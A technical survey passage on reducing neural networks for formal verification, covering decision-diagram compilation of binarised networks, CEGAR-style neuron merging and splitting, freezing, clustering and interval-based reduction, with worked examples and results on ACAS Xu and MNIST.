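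### Agreement away from region boundaries

Kumar and colleagues call the new network g a global linear approximation of the original network f. For a chosen distance ε, g must equal f at an input x whenever all inputs within ε of x have the same activation pattern. The definition does not constrain g at other inputs, so g may be wrong there by any amount and in either direction.

A function with a narrow spike shows why this is too weak for verification:

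f(x) = 100·[ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.01) + ReLU(x − 0.02)].

This network outputs 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 0.01, falls back to 0 at x = 0.02 and stays there. Its boundaries are at 0, 0.01 and 0.02. With ε = 0.01, every point between 0 and 0.02 is within ε of a boundary, so g has to match f only where f is 0, and g(x) = 0 satisfies the definition. The property "the output is below 0.5" then holds for g everywhere, but f violates it for every x from 0.005 to 0.015.

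A smaller ε reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With ε = 0.001, g has to match f from just above 0.001 up to 0.009, where f reaches 0.9. If g never exceeds 0.9, it still satisfies a limit of 0.95, even though f exceeds that limit at its peak.

Repairing the inference requires a limit on how much f can change between the inputs where the two networks agree. Suppose f changes by at most K per unit of distance, and every input in the region D lies within a distance r of another input in D where f and g are equal. If g never exceeds c − Kr on D, then f never exceeds c. In the example, K is 100. With ε = 0.001, r is also 0.001, so a copy that stays at or below 0.9 proves that f is at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, which is its peak. With ε = 0.01, the peak is 0.02 away from the nearest point where the functions must agree, so the zero function proves only that f is at most 2, and the false conclusion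 about 0.5 no longer follows.

Another possible condition is that g never falls below f. The two-hidden-layer construction meets this condition for networks with non-negative outputs, so it could not produce the zero function here. The definition alone does not guarantee this.

### Compiling binarised networks into decision diagrams

If the inputs can take only finitely many values, a more compact structure can replace the tree. Binarised networks use only +1 and −1 as weights and activations, and researchers usually give them black-and-white images. Each neuron then computes a logical function of true-or-false inputs. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compile networks with such inputs and step activations into forms that make later questions easy to answer. One of their examples is a neuron with real-valued weights that outputs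 1 when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52,

where A, B and C are 0 or 1. Checking all eight combinations shows that this happens exactly when at least two of the statements A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0 are true.

A binary decision diagram tests the inputs in a fixed order, like a tree, but joins branches that continue in the same way. If A = 1 and B = 0, or A = 0 and B = 1, one statement is true and C decides the result, so both branches lead to the same node. The diagram needs four nodes, whereas a full tree has seven. The difference grows quickly with the number of inputs. For a neuron that requires at least 50 of 100 statements to be true, the diagram needs about 2,500 nodes, whereas a full tree has 2¹⁰⁰ leaves.

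Counting takes one pass from the bottom of the diagram to the top. In the example, the node for C leads to 1 for one of its two values. If A = 1, three of the four combinations of B and C give 1, and if A = 0, one does, so the neuron outputs 1 for four of the eight inputs. Checking equivalence is just as simple, because each logical function has only one fully reduced diagram for a fixed order of tests. Two classifiers are top-1 equivalent on a region if and only if their diagrams match for every class. Shi and colleagues also use a diagram to find the smallest number of pixels that must flip to change a label, in time proportional to the diagram's size.

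The difficulty lies in building the diagram. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, turn every neuron into a condition of the form "at least k of these statements are true", build its diagram, and combine the diagrams layer by layer for a chosen input region. They trained binarised classifiers on MNIST images, most of them shrunk to fewer pixels, and gave each compilation eight hours:

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Test accuracy | Input region | Outcome |
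|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 28.6% | all inputs | 0.8 seconds, 18,864 nodes |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27.1% | all inputs | 3 hours, 153 million nodes |
| 64 | 10 | 49.2% | all inputs | ran out of time |
| 100 | 100 | 75.2% | up to 6 flipped pixels | failed for all ten images |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 88.2% | up to 6 flipped pixels | 4 minutes and 2.9 million nodes on average |

None of the networks the team compiled for all inputs was a useful classifier. Restricting the inputs to a smaller region made much larger networks feasible, and flipping six of 784 pixels still allows about 317 trillion images. The failure with 100 inputs and success with 784 fit the team's observation that the number of neurons per layer probably matters most.

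Zhang and colleagues also used exact counts to check NPAQ, an earlier tool that statistically estimates how many images in a region a binarised network misclassifies. In these tests, NPAQ was set to stay within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with a probability of at least 80%. Its estimates were that close in 89 of the 115 cases it finished, or 77%. For each combination of network and number of flips where both tools finished, Zhang and colleagues' tool was on average between 5 and 1,340 times as fast.

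Compilation becomes harder with more precise weights. Shi and colleagues note that compiling even one neuron with real-valued weights is NP-hard. With integer weights, the number of nodes in the diagram grows at most in proportion to the number of inputs times the sum of the absolute weights and threshold. Real weights can be converted to integers by multiplying them by a constant and dropping the remaining decimals, but each extra decimal place kept makes this bound about ten times as large. If the dropped decimals change any neuron's output, the diagram may describe a different network from the original. Shi and colleagues' method handled networks with hundreds of inputs, compared with dozens for an earlier method. *QVIP* (2022) concludes that decision-diagram methods can hardly extend to networks with several bits per value, because there are too many possible values.

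Sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), which Shi and colleagues use for whole networks, can branch on combinations of inputs instead of one input at a time. *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016) proves that for some functions they are exponentially smaller than diagrams that test single inputs in a fixed order, while the main queries stay efficient.

All these answers depend on a correct compiler, because an error in the diagram affects every query that uses it. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) notes that existing compilers for logical formulas don't guarantee that their output matches the input. Its toolchain converts the output of one leading compiler, D4, into a new form and produces a proof that this form is equivalent to the original formula. A checker verified in the proof assistant Lean 4 then confirms the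 proof. The toolchain handled all but the largest of D4's outputs for formulas from a recent counting competition.

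## Merging neurons so that the smaller network always errs upwards

A network can be much smaller than the original if its output only has to stay on one side of the original's output instead of matching it. Elboher and colleagues build such over-approximations by merging neurons so that the smaller network's output is never lower than the original's. Later papers call the method CEGAR-NN, after counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established technique for verifying complex systems.

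### Sorting neurons by their effect on the output

Pushing the output upwards requires knowing whether raising a neuron's value raises or lowers the output. For many neurons it does both, along different paths. Suppose a neuron h feeds three neurons a, b and c with weights 2, 4 and −1, and that the output rises with a and c but falls with b. Raising h then raises the output through a and lowers it through b and c.

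Elboher and colleagues replace such a neuron with several copies. Each copy has the same incoming weights and bias as h, so it computes the same value, but it keeps only some of the outgoing weights. They sort these weights by sign and by whether the neuron each one leads to raises or lowers the output. In the example, h gets three copies, one for each outgoing weight. The copy that feeds a is increasing, meaning that the output rises when it rises. The copies that feed b and c are decreasing, meaning that the output falls when they rise.

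The sorting starts at the output and works backwards, since a neuron's effect on the output depends on the neurons after it. No neuron needs more than four copies, so the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network become at most 1,200. The enlarged network gives the same output as the original on every input.

### Merging by maximum and minimum

The method then merges pairs of neurons in the same layer and class. If both are increasing, the merged neuron takes the larger of their two incoming weights from each neuron in the previous layer, and the larger bias. If both are decreasing, it takes the smaller weights and bias. Each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original neurons' corresponding weights.

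Merging two increasing neurons cannot lower the output, provided that no value entering their layer is negative. Larger weights then give a larger weighted sum, so the merged neuron's value t is at least as large as the original values h₁ and h₂. Where a neuron in the next layer used ah₁ + bh₂, it now uses (a + b)t. If a and b are positive, this sum can only go up, and it feeds an increasing neuron. If they are negative, the sum can only go down, and it feeds a decreasing neuron. Both changes push the output up. The same argument, with the inequalities reversed, applies to merging decreasing neurons.

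Elboher and colleagues illustrate this with three increasing neurons whose incoming weights are (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). If their outgoing weights are 5, 3 and 4, the network is

y = 5ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 3ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

Merging the first two neurons gives incoming weights of 4 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 8:

g₁ = 8ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

Merging the third neuron as well leaves

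g₂ = 12ReLU(4x₁ − x₂).

At (1, 0), the three networks output 25, 40 and 48.

Merging can continue until each hidden layer has at most four neurons, one per class, or stop earlier to limit the error. Elboher and colleagues tried a version that samples some inputs beforehand and stops merging when the merged network violates the property on one of them. It starts by merging the pair of neurons whose incoming weights differ least. In the example, these are the first and third neurons, whose weights differ by at most 1. Merging them gives 9ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) + 3ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), which outputs 30 at (1, 0), much closer to 25 than the 40 from merging the first two.

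### Why the inputs must not be negative

At (0, −1), the original network in the example outputs 25, but g₁ outputs 20 and g₂ only 12. The supposed upper bounds are too low, and each merge increases the error. A verifier using g₂ could wrongly report that the output near this input stays below 15.

This happens because x₂ is negative. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the order of the weights, so at x₂ = −1 the smaller weight −3 contributes 3 while the larger weight −1 contributes 1. Elboher and colleagues state their result for every input x, but their explanation of the example relies on x₁ and x₂ being outputs of earlier ReLUs, which are never negative. This is always true from the second hidden layer onwards, but the first hidden layer takes the network's own inputs. Pixel values between 0 and 1 meet the condition, whereas normalised sensor readings like those of ACAS Xu can be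 negative.

Shifting the inputs repairs the argument. If x₂ is never below −1, one can use z = x₂ + 1 instead, which is never negative, and adjust the biases to compensate. The three weighted sums become

x₁ − 2z + 2, 4x₁ − z + 1 and 2x₁ − 3z + 3.

The largest bias is 3, so merging all three neurons now gives 12ReLU(4x₁ − z + 3). At (0, −1), where z = 0, this equals 36, which is above the true output of 25.

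The shift adds no neurons, but it requires a lower limit for every input that can be negative. The merged network bounds the original only when those inputs are at or above their limits. The bound also becomes looser elsewhere. At (1, 0), the shifted version outputs 72 instead of 48. A user can avoid the shift by leaving the first hidden layer unmerged.

With other activation functions, the problem can occur in every layer. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) studies a related method that gives merged neurons ranges of weights instead of single weights. The method is sound for ReLU but can fail for leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them by zero. In the paper's counterexample, two hidden neurons have the values 1 and −0.5, and each determines one output. The merged neuron has a single value and only non-negative outgoing weights, so it cannot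 produce one positive and one negative output. The paper proves which activation functions make the method sound and proposes changes to it for common functions that do not. Negative hidden values would also break the argument for maximum and minimum merging unless one shifts them first.

### Splitting merged neurons again

Merging often goes too far for the property in question, so the method includes a loop that undoes part of it:

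1. Merge neurons to get a small network.
2. Run a verifier on it. If it finds no violation, the property holds, and the loop ends.
3. If the verifier returns a counterexample, test it on the original network. If it is genuine, the loop ends.
4. If it is spurious, split a merged neuron and return to the second step.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the example lie between 0 and 1, and the property is y ≤ 35. The verifier may return (1, 0) as a counterexample, since g₂ outputs 48 there. The original network outputs 25 at that point, so the counterexample is spurious.

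To choose what to split off, Elboher and colleagues look for an original neuron that merging has distorted badly at this input. For each incoming connection, they multiply the change in its weight by the change in the neuron's value, and they pick the neuron with the largest product. At (1, 0), the three original neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has the value 4. For the neuron with weights (1, −2), the weight from x₁ rose by 3 and the value also rose by 3, which gives a product of 9. The products for the other two are 0 and 4. Splitting off the neuron with weights (1, −2) gives

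5ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 7ReLU(4x₁ − x₂).

The largest output of this network on the box is 33, which proves the property with two neurons instead of three.

The loop always terminates if the underlying verifier does. All merging happens at the start, and each split adds a neuron, so after finitely many rounds no merged neurons remain. The network then has the same outputs as the original, and spurious counterexamples are impossible. But this last network is the enlarged one from the sorting step, with up to four times as many hidden neurons as the original. In the worst case, the verifier runs many failed rounds and then has to solve a harder query than the original one.

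### What the ACAS Xu experiments found

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They ran each query with the verifier Marabou alone and with Marabou inside the merging loop, allowing up to 20 hours each time. One set of queries checked two safety properties on every network. The other checked robustness at 20 inputs per network, testing whether a change of up to 0.1 could make the second-best advisory overtake the best one.

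| | Safety properties | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 90 | 900 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 seconds | 0.026 seconds |
| Median time for Marabou alone | 63,671 seconds | 15.07 seconds |
| Average size of the final network (originally 310 nodes) | 385 nodes | 104.4 nodes |

The medians cover only queries that both versions solved. For the safety properties, merging cut the median from almost 18 hours to about 17 minutes and solved more queries. For robustness, merging was much faster on the 805 queries it solved, but Marabou alone solved all of those and 88 more. The robustness queries were relatively easy, because the team chose inputs where the best advisory was far ahead of the runner-up.

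The safety results are further evidence that the number of neurons is a poor measure of difficulty. The networks that settled those queries were on average 24% larger than the originals, yet the whole process took a small fraction of the time. Elboher and colleagues suggest this is because many of the original neurons were still merged. Another reason may be that all copies of a neuron from the sorting step have the same incoming weights and bias, so they switch on and off together, and four copies allow no more activation patterns than one neuron.

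Elboher and colleagues' safety results show that a larger network can be easier to verify. This weakens their argument about another of their experiments, in which the final networks averaged 268.8 nodes. They call this 13% reduction highly beneficial because verification becomes exponentially harder with size, but the reduction is little evidence by itself that the networks became easier to verify.

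In their comparison of starting points, merging neurons as far as possible almost always took less total time than stopping early, although it can require more splits. The coarsest networks were so easy to verify that failed attempts took little time.

### Reusing what the verifier has already ruled out

After each split, the method restarts verification from scratch, although the new network differs only slightly from the last one. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, reuse some of the work from earlier runs.

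Suppose the verifier has shown that no violation occurs while a merged increasing neuron v is on, and the loop then splits v into v₁ and v₂. Any input that causes a violation in the new network also causes one in the old network, because the old output is at least as high. If v₁ and v₂ are both on, v is on too, because its value is at least as high as theirs. The verifier has already excluded violations with v on, so it records the rule "v₁ is off or v₂ is off". Whenever it assumes that v₁ is on, it can immediately set v₂ to off. For decreasing neurons, the rule is that at least one of the two is on.

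The reasoning supports a stronger rule. If either v₁ or v₂ is on, v is on too, so both must be off in any violation. The stronger rule would remove three of the four on-off combinations, while the published rule removes only one. Both rules, like merging itself, require the layer's inputs to be non-negative.

The verifier usually excludes a case under other assumptions, so it must check that these still apply. It must have made the same choices for neurons in earlier layers and for the other neurons in the same layer. In later layers, it must have set every increasing neuron to on and every decreasing one to off. These conditions limit how often the rule applies, and checking them requires changing the verifier's internal code. The original merging loop, by contrast, works with any verifier that returns counterexamples.

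The team compared the new version with the original loop on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of two hours each. Timeouts fell from 125 to 102. The new version solved 28 queries that the original did not, but did not solve five that the original did. It was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, not counting differences of up to five seconds. Queries averaged only 7.2 search states with the original and 5.6 with the new version, so there was little repeated work to save. The added code took about 82 seconds of the average 885-second runtime.

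### Freezing neurons at a bound

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) sorts neurons only into increasing and decreasing ones, ignoring the signs of their outgoing weights, so the network grows to at most twice its original size instead of four times. In the earlier example, the copies of h that feed b and c are both decreasing, so one copy can serve both. Merging remains sound because outgoing weights from decreasing neurons to the same target always have the same sign.

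They add a second simplification, called freezing. It replaces an increasing neuron with its upper limit on the input region, or a decreasing neuron with its lower limit, so the output again cannot fall. The neuron becomes a constant, which the next layer can absorb into its biases.

Freezing can be far more accurate than merging, as the small network from the earlier sections shows, y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). On the same box as before, where x₁ is at most 0.6 and x₂ at most 0.5, the true maximum is 1. Merging the first two neurons, which are both increasing, gives 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with a maximum of 2. Freezing the second neuron at its upper limit of 0.5 gives a maximum of 1.1. Freezing the third neuron, which is decreasing, at its lower limit of 0 deletes it and also gives a maximum of 1.1.

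After freezing, the new network is valid only in the region for which the limits hold. The limits need computing only once, on the original network. Liu and colleagues prove that any sequence of merging and freezing steps gives the same network as one that does all the freezing first, from the last layer to the first. In that order, each neuron's original limits are still valid when it is frozen, because changing a layer does not affect the values in earlier layers.

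The order of merging matters when merged neurons lie in adjacent layers. Suppose u₁ and u₂ feed t₁ with weights 1 and 4, and t₂ with weights 3 and 2, and all four neurons are increasing. Merging u₁ and u₂ first gives weights of 1 + 4 = 5 and 3 + 2 = 5, and merging t₁ and t₂ then keeps the maximum, 5. Merging t₁ and t₂ first gives maxima of 3 and 4, which then add up to 7. Both results are valid upper bounds. However, splitting only u₁ and u₂ in the network with weight 5, using the maxima 3 and 4 as weights, can make the network less accurate. When u₁ and u₂ both equal 1, the sum rises from 5 to 7. Liu and colleagues avoid such errors by recording the dependencies between merges and undoing a merge only if no remaining merge depends on it.

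The NARv tool helped most on hard queries. One experiment used a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, with 25 robustness queries for each of four perturbation sizes and a limit of ten hours. At the smallest size, 0.02, Marabou took 60 seconds on average by itself and 100 seconds with NARv. At the largest size, 0.05, it solved 7 of the 25 queries by itself and 20 with NARv. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, NARv raised the number of queries Marabou solved from 16 to 34 of 48, and the number solved by Planet, another complete verifier, from 1 to 21.

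Liu and colleagues also compared NARv with CEGAR-NN on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each of four perturbation sizes. The limit was one hour per query:

| Perturbation | Solved by NARv | Solved by CEGAR-NN, full merging | Solved by CEGAR-NN, stopping early | Final hidden neurons, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 | 884 | 892 | 271, 828, 860 |
| 0.02 | 881 | 731 | 815 | 210, 824, 882 |
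| 0.03 | 893 | 368 | 497 | 212, 784, 887 |
| 0.04 | 886 | 233 | 327 | 229, 684, 884 |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, CEGAR-NN's final networks had more than twice as many hidden neurons as the originals, whereas in the robustness experiments of Elboher and colleagues they had shrunk by two thirds. The queries may explain part of the difference, since Liu and colleagues checked whether any other advisory could win, not just the runner-up. Stopping the merging early also worked better than merging fully, the reverse of the earlier finding, so the best starting point seems to depend on the queries. The comparison does not include Marabou run on its own, so it does not show whether NARv beats direct verification on these networks.

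### Changing the limit as well as the network

In *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022) try to avoid spurious counterexamples by raising the limit in the property. Their example is the network y = 3ReLU(10x) + 4ReLU(x), with x between 20 and 21 and the property y ≤ 800. Its output lies between 680 and 714, so the property holds. Merging the two neurons gives 7ReLU(10x), whose outputs lie between 1,400 and 1,470, all above the limit, so every input becomes a spurious counterexample.

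The merged network's lowest output is 1,400 and the original's highest is 714, so merging raises the output by at least 686 for every input. If the merged network never exceeds 800 + 686 = 1,486, the original never exceeds 800. The merged network's maximum is 1,470, which proves the property without splitting.

In a comparison on ACAS Xu and three digit classifiers, the new method finished 2,674 queries and CEGAR-NN finished 1,618. The new method finished more queries on ACAS Xu (851 against 397) but fewer on one of the digit classifiers (529 against 595).

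However, the raised limit proves nothing beyond what the bounds used to calculate it already prove. Let u be the computed upper bound on the original's output, l the lower bound on the merged network's output, and c the limit. If l is above u, the new limit is c + l − u. The merged network's output is always at least l, so it can stay within the new limit only if u ≤ c, which already means that the original satisfies the property. In the example, the bound of 714 proves y ≤ 800 without the merged network. If u is above c, the new limit is below l, so every input violates it.

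The improvement therefore probably comes from computing good bounds on the original network, which a user could do before merging anything. The team's test of different bounds also supports this. The method finished 397 ACAS Xu queries with interval bounds, the same number as CEGAR-NN, and 851 with bounds from a more precise method that tracks how neurons depend on the inputs.

### Comparison with current verifiers

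These experiments measured the benefit of merging for Marabou and Planet. Verifiers that handle ACAS Xu directly have since improved, and α,β-CROWN settled every ACAS Xu query in the 2026 competition. The competition used different queries and hardware, so the times are not comparable, but the result leaves little room for merging to help on networks of this size. The experiments do not show whether merging would speed up a current verifier on larger networks.

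Merging could still make proofs easier to check. A proof records why no violation exists, and it grows with the number of case splits the verifier makes. In 2025, Elboher and colleagues proposed a loop that runs an ordinary verifier on the merged network and generates the two-part proof described earlier only if the verifier finds no violation. If the loop cannot complete either part, it refines the network and tries again. They expect smaller networks to give shorter proofs but have not tested this.

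## Merging neurons that behave alike and carrying the error along

Taking the maximum or minimum of two neurons' weights keeps the smaller network's output on one side of the original's, but doesn't limit the gap between the two outputs. Other methods merge neurons whose values are close and calculate how much the merge can change the output. For a proof, the values have to stay close on every input in the region, not just the tested ones.

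### Grouping neurons by their values on data

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) runs sample images through a network and records each neuron's value on every image. It then uses k-means clustering to group neurons in the same layer that have similar values across the images. The method keeps the neuron nearest the centre of each group, with its incoming weights unchanged, and deletes the others. The remaining neuron gets the sum of the group's outgoing weights.

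Suppose neurons p and q have the values (0.9, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.3, 0) on three images, and the next layer uses 2p + q. If the method merges the two neurons and keeps p, the next layer uses 3p instead. The result changes from 2.6 to 2.7 on the first image and from 0.7 to 0.6 on the second, and stays 0 on the third.

The method works from the first hidden layer to the last. In each layer, it searches for the smallest number of groups of neurons that keeps the network's accuracy above a chosen threshold. On MNIST classifiers with six hidden layers, Ashok and colleagues allowed accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point and could remove 5.7% of the neurons from a network with 50 neurons per layer, 30.2% with 200 and 61.7% with 1,000. DeepPoly, a bound propagation method similar to CROWN, ran out of time after an hour on the widest network but finished in under 21 minutes on the merged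 version, although these proofs cover only the merged network.

### Why similar values on data are not enough

Two neurons can agree on all the sample inputs and differ elsewhere in the region. Take p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(10x), and the sample inputs −1 and 0. Both neurons output 0 on both samples, so merging replaces p + q with 2p. But for x between −0.1 and 0.1, the original sum reaches 1.1 and the merged one reaches only 0.2.

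Ashok and colleagues add an error bound so that proofs about the merged network also apply to the original. They measure the distance ε between the values of a deleted neuron and those of the neuron that replaced it, then widen the replacement's limits by ε before calculating the next layer's limits. In their example, the correct class scores at least 5 in the merged network and its rival at most 4. Widening changes these limits to 5 − 2ε and 4 + ε, so the proof holds for the original network if ε is below ⅓.

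However, they measure ε only on the sample inputs, while their theorem applies it to the whole box around an image. In the example with p and q, ε is 0, so the widened upper limit is still 0.2. A user would conclude that the output never exceeds 0.2, although the original network's output reaches 1.1. The theorem needs an ε that limits the difference between the two neurons throughout the box, and finding one requires a separate proof.

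Even with ε measured on samples, the method could remove few neurons before it lost the proofs. Ashok and colleagues tested it on a network with six layers of 300 neurons, for which DeepPoly proved robustness on 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes:

| Neurons removed | Images for which the proof carried back | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 13.3% | 195 | 36 minutes |
| 15.3% | 190 | 36 minutes |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 minutes |
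| 19.4% | 0 | 34 minutes |

In the last case, DeepPoly still proved the merged network robust on 196 images, but the widened limits were too loose to transfer any of these proofs to the original network. Ladner and Althoff point out that 80–90% of the neurons remain when a user requires formal error bounds. About 60% remained in a network of the same shape when only accuracy mattered.

### Comparing weights instead of values

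Similar incoming weights limit how much two neurons can differ over a whole region, which similar values on samples do not. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) calls two neurons in a layer δ-bisimilar if their biases, and their weights from each neuron in the previous layer, differ by at most δ. The name comes from bisimulation, a relation between two systems that match each other's behaviour at every step.

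If the absolute values entering the layer add up to at most M, the weighted sums of two δ-bisimilar neurons differ by at most δ(M + 1), and the ReLU cannot enlarge this difference. For example,

p = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) and q = ReLU(1.1x₁ + 1.9x₂ + 0.1)

are δ-bisimilar with δ = 0.1. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, M is 2 and the limit is 0.3. The true difference is at most 0.2. The limit becomes much looser with many inputs. For 784 pixels between 0 and 1, M is 784, so even δ = 0.001 allows a difference of 0.785.

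With δ = 0, merging leaves the output unchanged. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest network related to the original by exact bisimulation. Because requiring exact bisimulation limits how far a network can shrink, the paper also defines an approximate version and bounds the resulting change in the output.

*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) takes two existing networks, such as an original and its compressed copy, and joins them into one network that feeds the same input to both. If one has fewer layers, the method pads it with layers that pass values through unchanged. A final layer subtracts one output from the other, so bounds on the joined network's output are also bounds on the error.

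### Using ranges as weights

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) merges neurons to form an interval neural network, whose weights are ranges instead of single numbers. The ranges are wide enough to cover every merged neuron, so the new network bounds the original's output from above and below.

Suppose p = ReLU(2x + 1) and q = ReLU(3x + 1), and the next layer uses 2p − q. A merged neuron can have the incoming weight range [2, 3]. At x = 1, its value lies between 3 and 4, which covers both p = 3 and q = 4. Adding the outgoing weights, as DeepAbstract does, would give the merged neuron an outgoing weight of 2 − 1 = 1 and a result between 3 and 4. The true value is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, which is outside this range.

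The outgoing weight must therefore also be a range. Both original weights lie between −1 and 2, and the merged neuron replaces two neurons, so twice this range, [−2, 4], is safe. The result lies between −8 and 16. This range contains the true value but is far wider than the range of 2 to 5 obtained by bounding p and q separately.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal use a mixed-integer program to calculate the interval network's output range. Their experiments show a trade-off between computing time and precision. Ashok and colleagues criticise the method for randomly choosing which neurons to merge and note that it was tested only on ACAS Xu networks. The ranges can also become too wide to be useful. Ladner and Althoff cite a later interval method that reduced ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons in total, but its output sets had a radius of up to 10¹⁷, too large to verify the given properties.

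### Replacing nearly constant neurons with their ranges

In their 2025 journal paper, Ladner and Althoff keep each weight as a single number and use ranges only for the biases. They compute lower and upper limits for each neuron over the input region. Neurons whose limits all lie within a tolerance δ of a common value y form a merge bucket. The method deletes these neurons, multiplies their limits by their outgoing weights, and adds the results to the next layer's biases.

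Suppose three neurons have the limits [0, 0.02], [0.01, 0.03] and [0, 0.01]. With y = 0.015 and δ = 0.015, they fit into one bucket. If their weights to a neuron in the next layer are 2, −1 and 3, their contributions are

2 × [0, 0.02] = [0, 0.04],
−1 × [0.01, 0.03] = [−0.03, −0.01],
3 × [0, 0.01] = [0, 0.03].

These add up to [−0.03, 0.06]. If the next neuron's bias was 0.5, it becomes the range [0.47, 0.56].

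This method is sound because, for every input in the region, the deleted neurons' values lie within their limits, so their combined contribution lies within the range added to the bias. The other neurons in the layer are unchanged, so the weighted sum in the original network is one of the values that the reduced network allows. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the reduced network's output set contains the original output. If this set contains no unsafe output, the original network is safe on the whole region.

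The error depends only on the width of each neuron's limits and the size of its outgoing weights, not on the common value y, so the neurons don't have to resemble each other. In the example, the method could also delete a neuron that stays between 0.70 and 0.71, and it would add only that neuron's narrow range. Deleting a neuron adds little error when the neuron hardly varies, so the argument works for any activation function that acts on one neuron at a time.

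The calculation also discards any relation between the deleted neurons. Suppose two of them always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 0.02, and their outgoing weights are 5 and −5. Their contributions cancel for every input, but the method adds the intervals [0, 0.1] and [−0.1, 0] to get [−0.1, 0.1]. If the shared value ranged from 0 to 1, the result would be [−5, 5]. Keeping one neuron and giving it the sum of the two outgoing weights would cause no error in either case.

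### Reducing the network during verification

Computing accurate limits for every neuron before deleting any would use up much of the time that the reduction is meant to save. Ladner and Althoff's verifier represents the possible values in each layer as a zonotope, which is expensive in wide layers. They avoid building large zonotopes by looking one layer ahead:

1. Enclose the current layer's zonotope in a box, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each value.
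2. Use interval arithmetic to compute limits for the neurons in the next layer.
3. Form merge buckets and delete the neurons in them.
4. Pass the original zonotope through the smaller layer, and repeat.

The box leaves out how the values depend on each other, so the limits for the next layer can be loose. The method may keep a neuron it could have deleted, or add too wide a range for one it deletes. Both outcomes are safe, and the method still uses the zonotope, rather than the loose limits, for the neurons that remain.

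The common values can be fixed in advance or depend on the image. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1, the fixed values are 0 and 1, where the function levels off. For ReLU, the only fixed value is 0. Using it with a tolerance of 0 deletes only the neurons that are always off, so the reduced network is equivalent to the original on the region. Alternatively, the method can take the midpoint of each neuron's limits as a possible common value.

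The program chooses δ automatically, based on a target share of neurons to keep. It raises δ tenfold until few enough neurons remain, then refines it by bisection. The target starts very small, and the program raises it if verification fails. The refinement loops in the previous section used a counterexample to decide which neurons to split, whereas this search only changes the overall target. When the target reaches 100%, the program verifies the original network. Even then, the zonotope method may fail to prove the property, leaving the query unresolved.

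### How many neurons remain

Ladner and Althoff's 2023 preprint tests the method on image classifiers, using 100 correctly classified images per experiment. On MNIST networks with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons, only 5–15% of the neurons remained on average, and the team could still verify all the images. Each pixel could change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tolerance was also 0.01.

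Another experiment varied both numbers on two networks with six layers of 200 neurons, one with sigmoid activations and one with ReLU. "Verified" gives the number of images that the team could verify on the reduced network, as a percentage of those it could verify on the original:

| Change per pixel | Tolerance δ | Sigmoid: neurons left | Sigmoid: verified | ReLU: neurons left | ReLU: verified |
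|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 23.9% | 69% | 55.0% | 76% |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 37.0% | 99% | 55.0% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.0001 | 63.8% | 100% | 56.2% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 13.2% | 98% | 31.4% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 27.8% | 100% | 28.5% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 58.8% | 100% | 28.8% | 100% |

A larger tolerance removed many more neurons from the sigmoid network but lost some proofs, while it made little difference to the size of the ReLU network. When each pixel could change by up to 0.005, raising the tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.1 deleted only about one more ReLU neuron in a hundred and lost almost a quarter of the proofs. Ladner and Althoff explain that most of the ReLU neurons they merged were always off. The exact methods in the earlier section on stable neurons would delete those too, so allowing an error brought almost no benefit. A sigmoid neuron never outputs exactly 0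 or 1, so an exact method has no such neurons to delete.

A larger tolerance can even leave the network with more neurons. With changes of up to 0.001, the ReLU network kept 31.4% of its neurons at the largest tolerance and 28.8% at the smallest. Merging too many neurons in early layers widens the limits in later layers, so fewer neurons there fit into a bucket.

The pixel changes are small in all these tests. A change of 0.01 is about two and a half steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, while the digit experiments on freezing neurons in the previous section went up to 0.05. Merging removes fewer neurons as the region grows, because more neurons vary. With a tolerance of 0.01, raising the change per pixel from 0.001 to 0.005 increased the share of neurons left from 27.8% to 37.0% for the sigmoid network and from 28.5% to 55.0% for the ReLU network.

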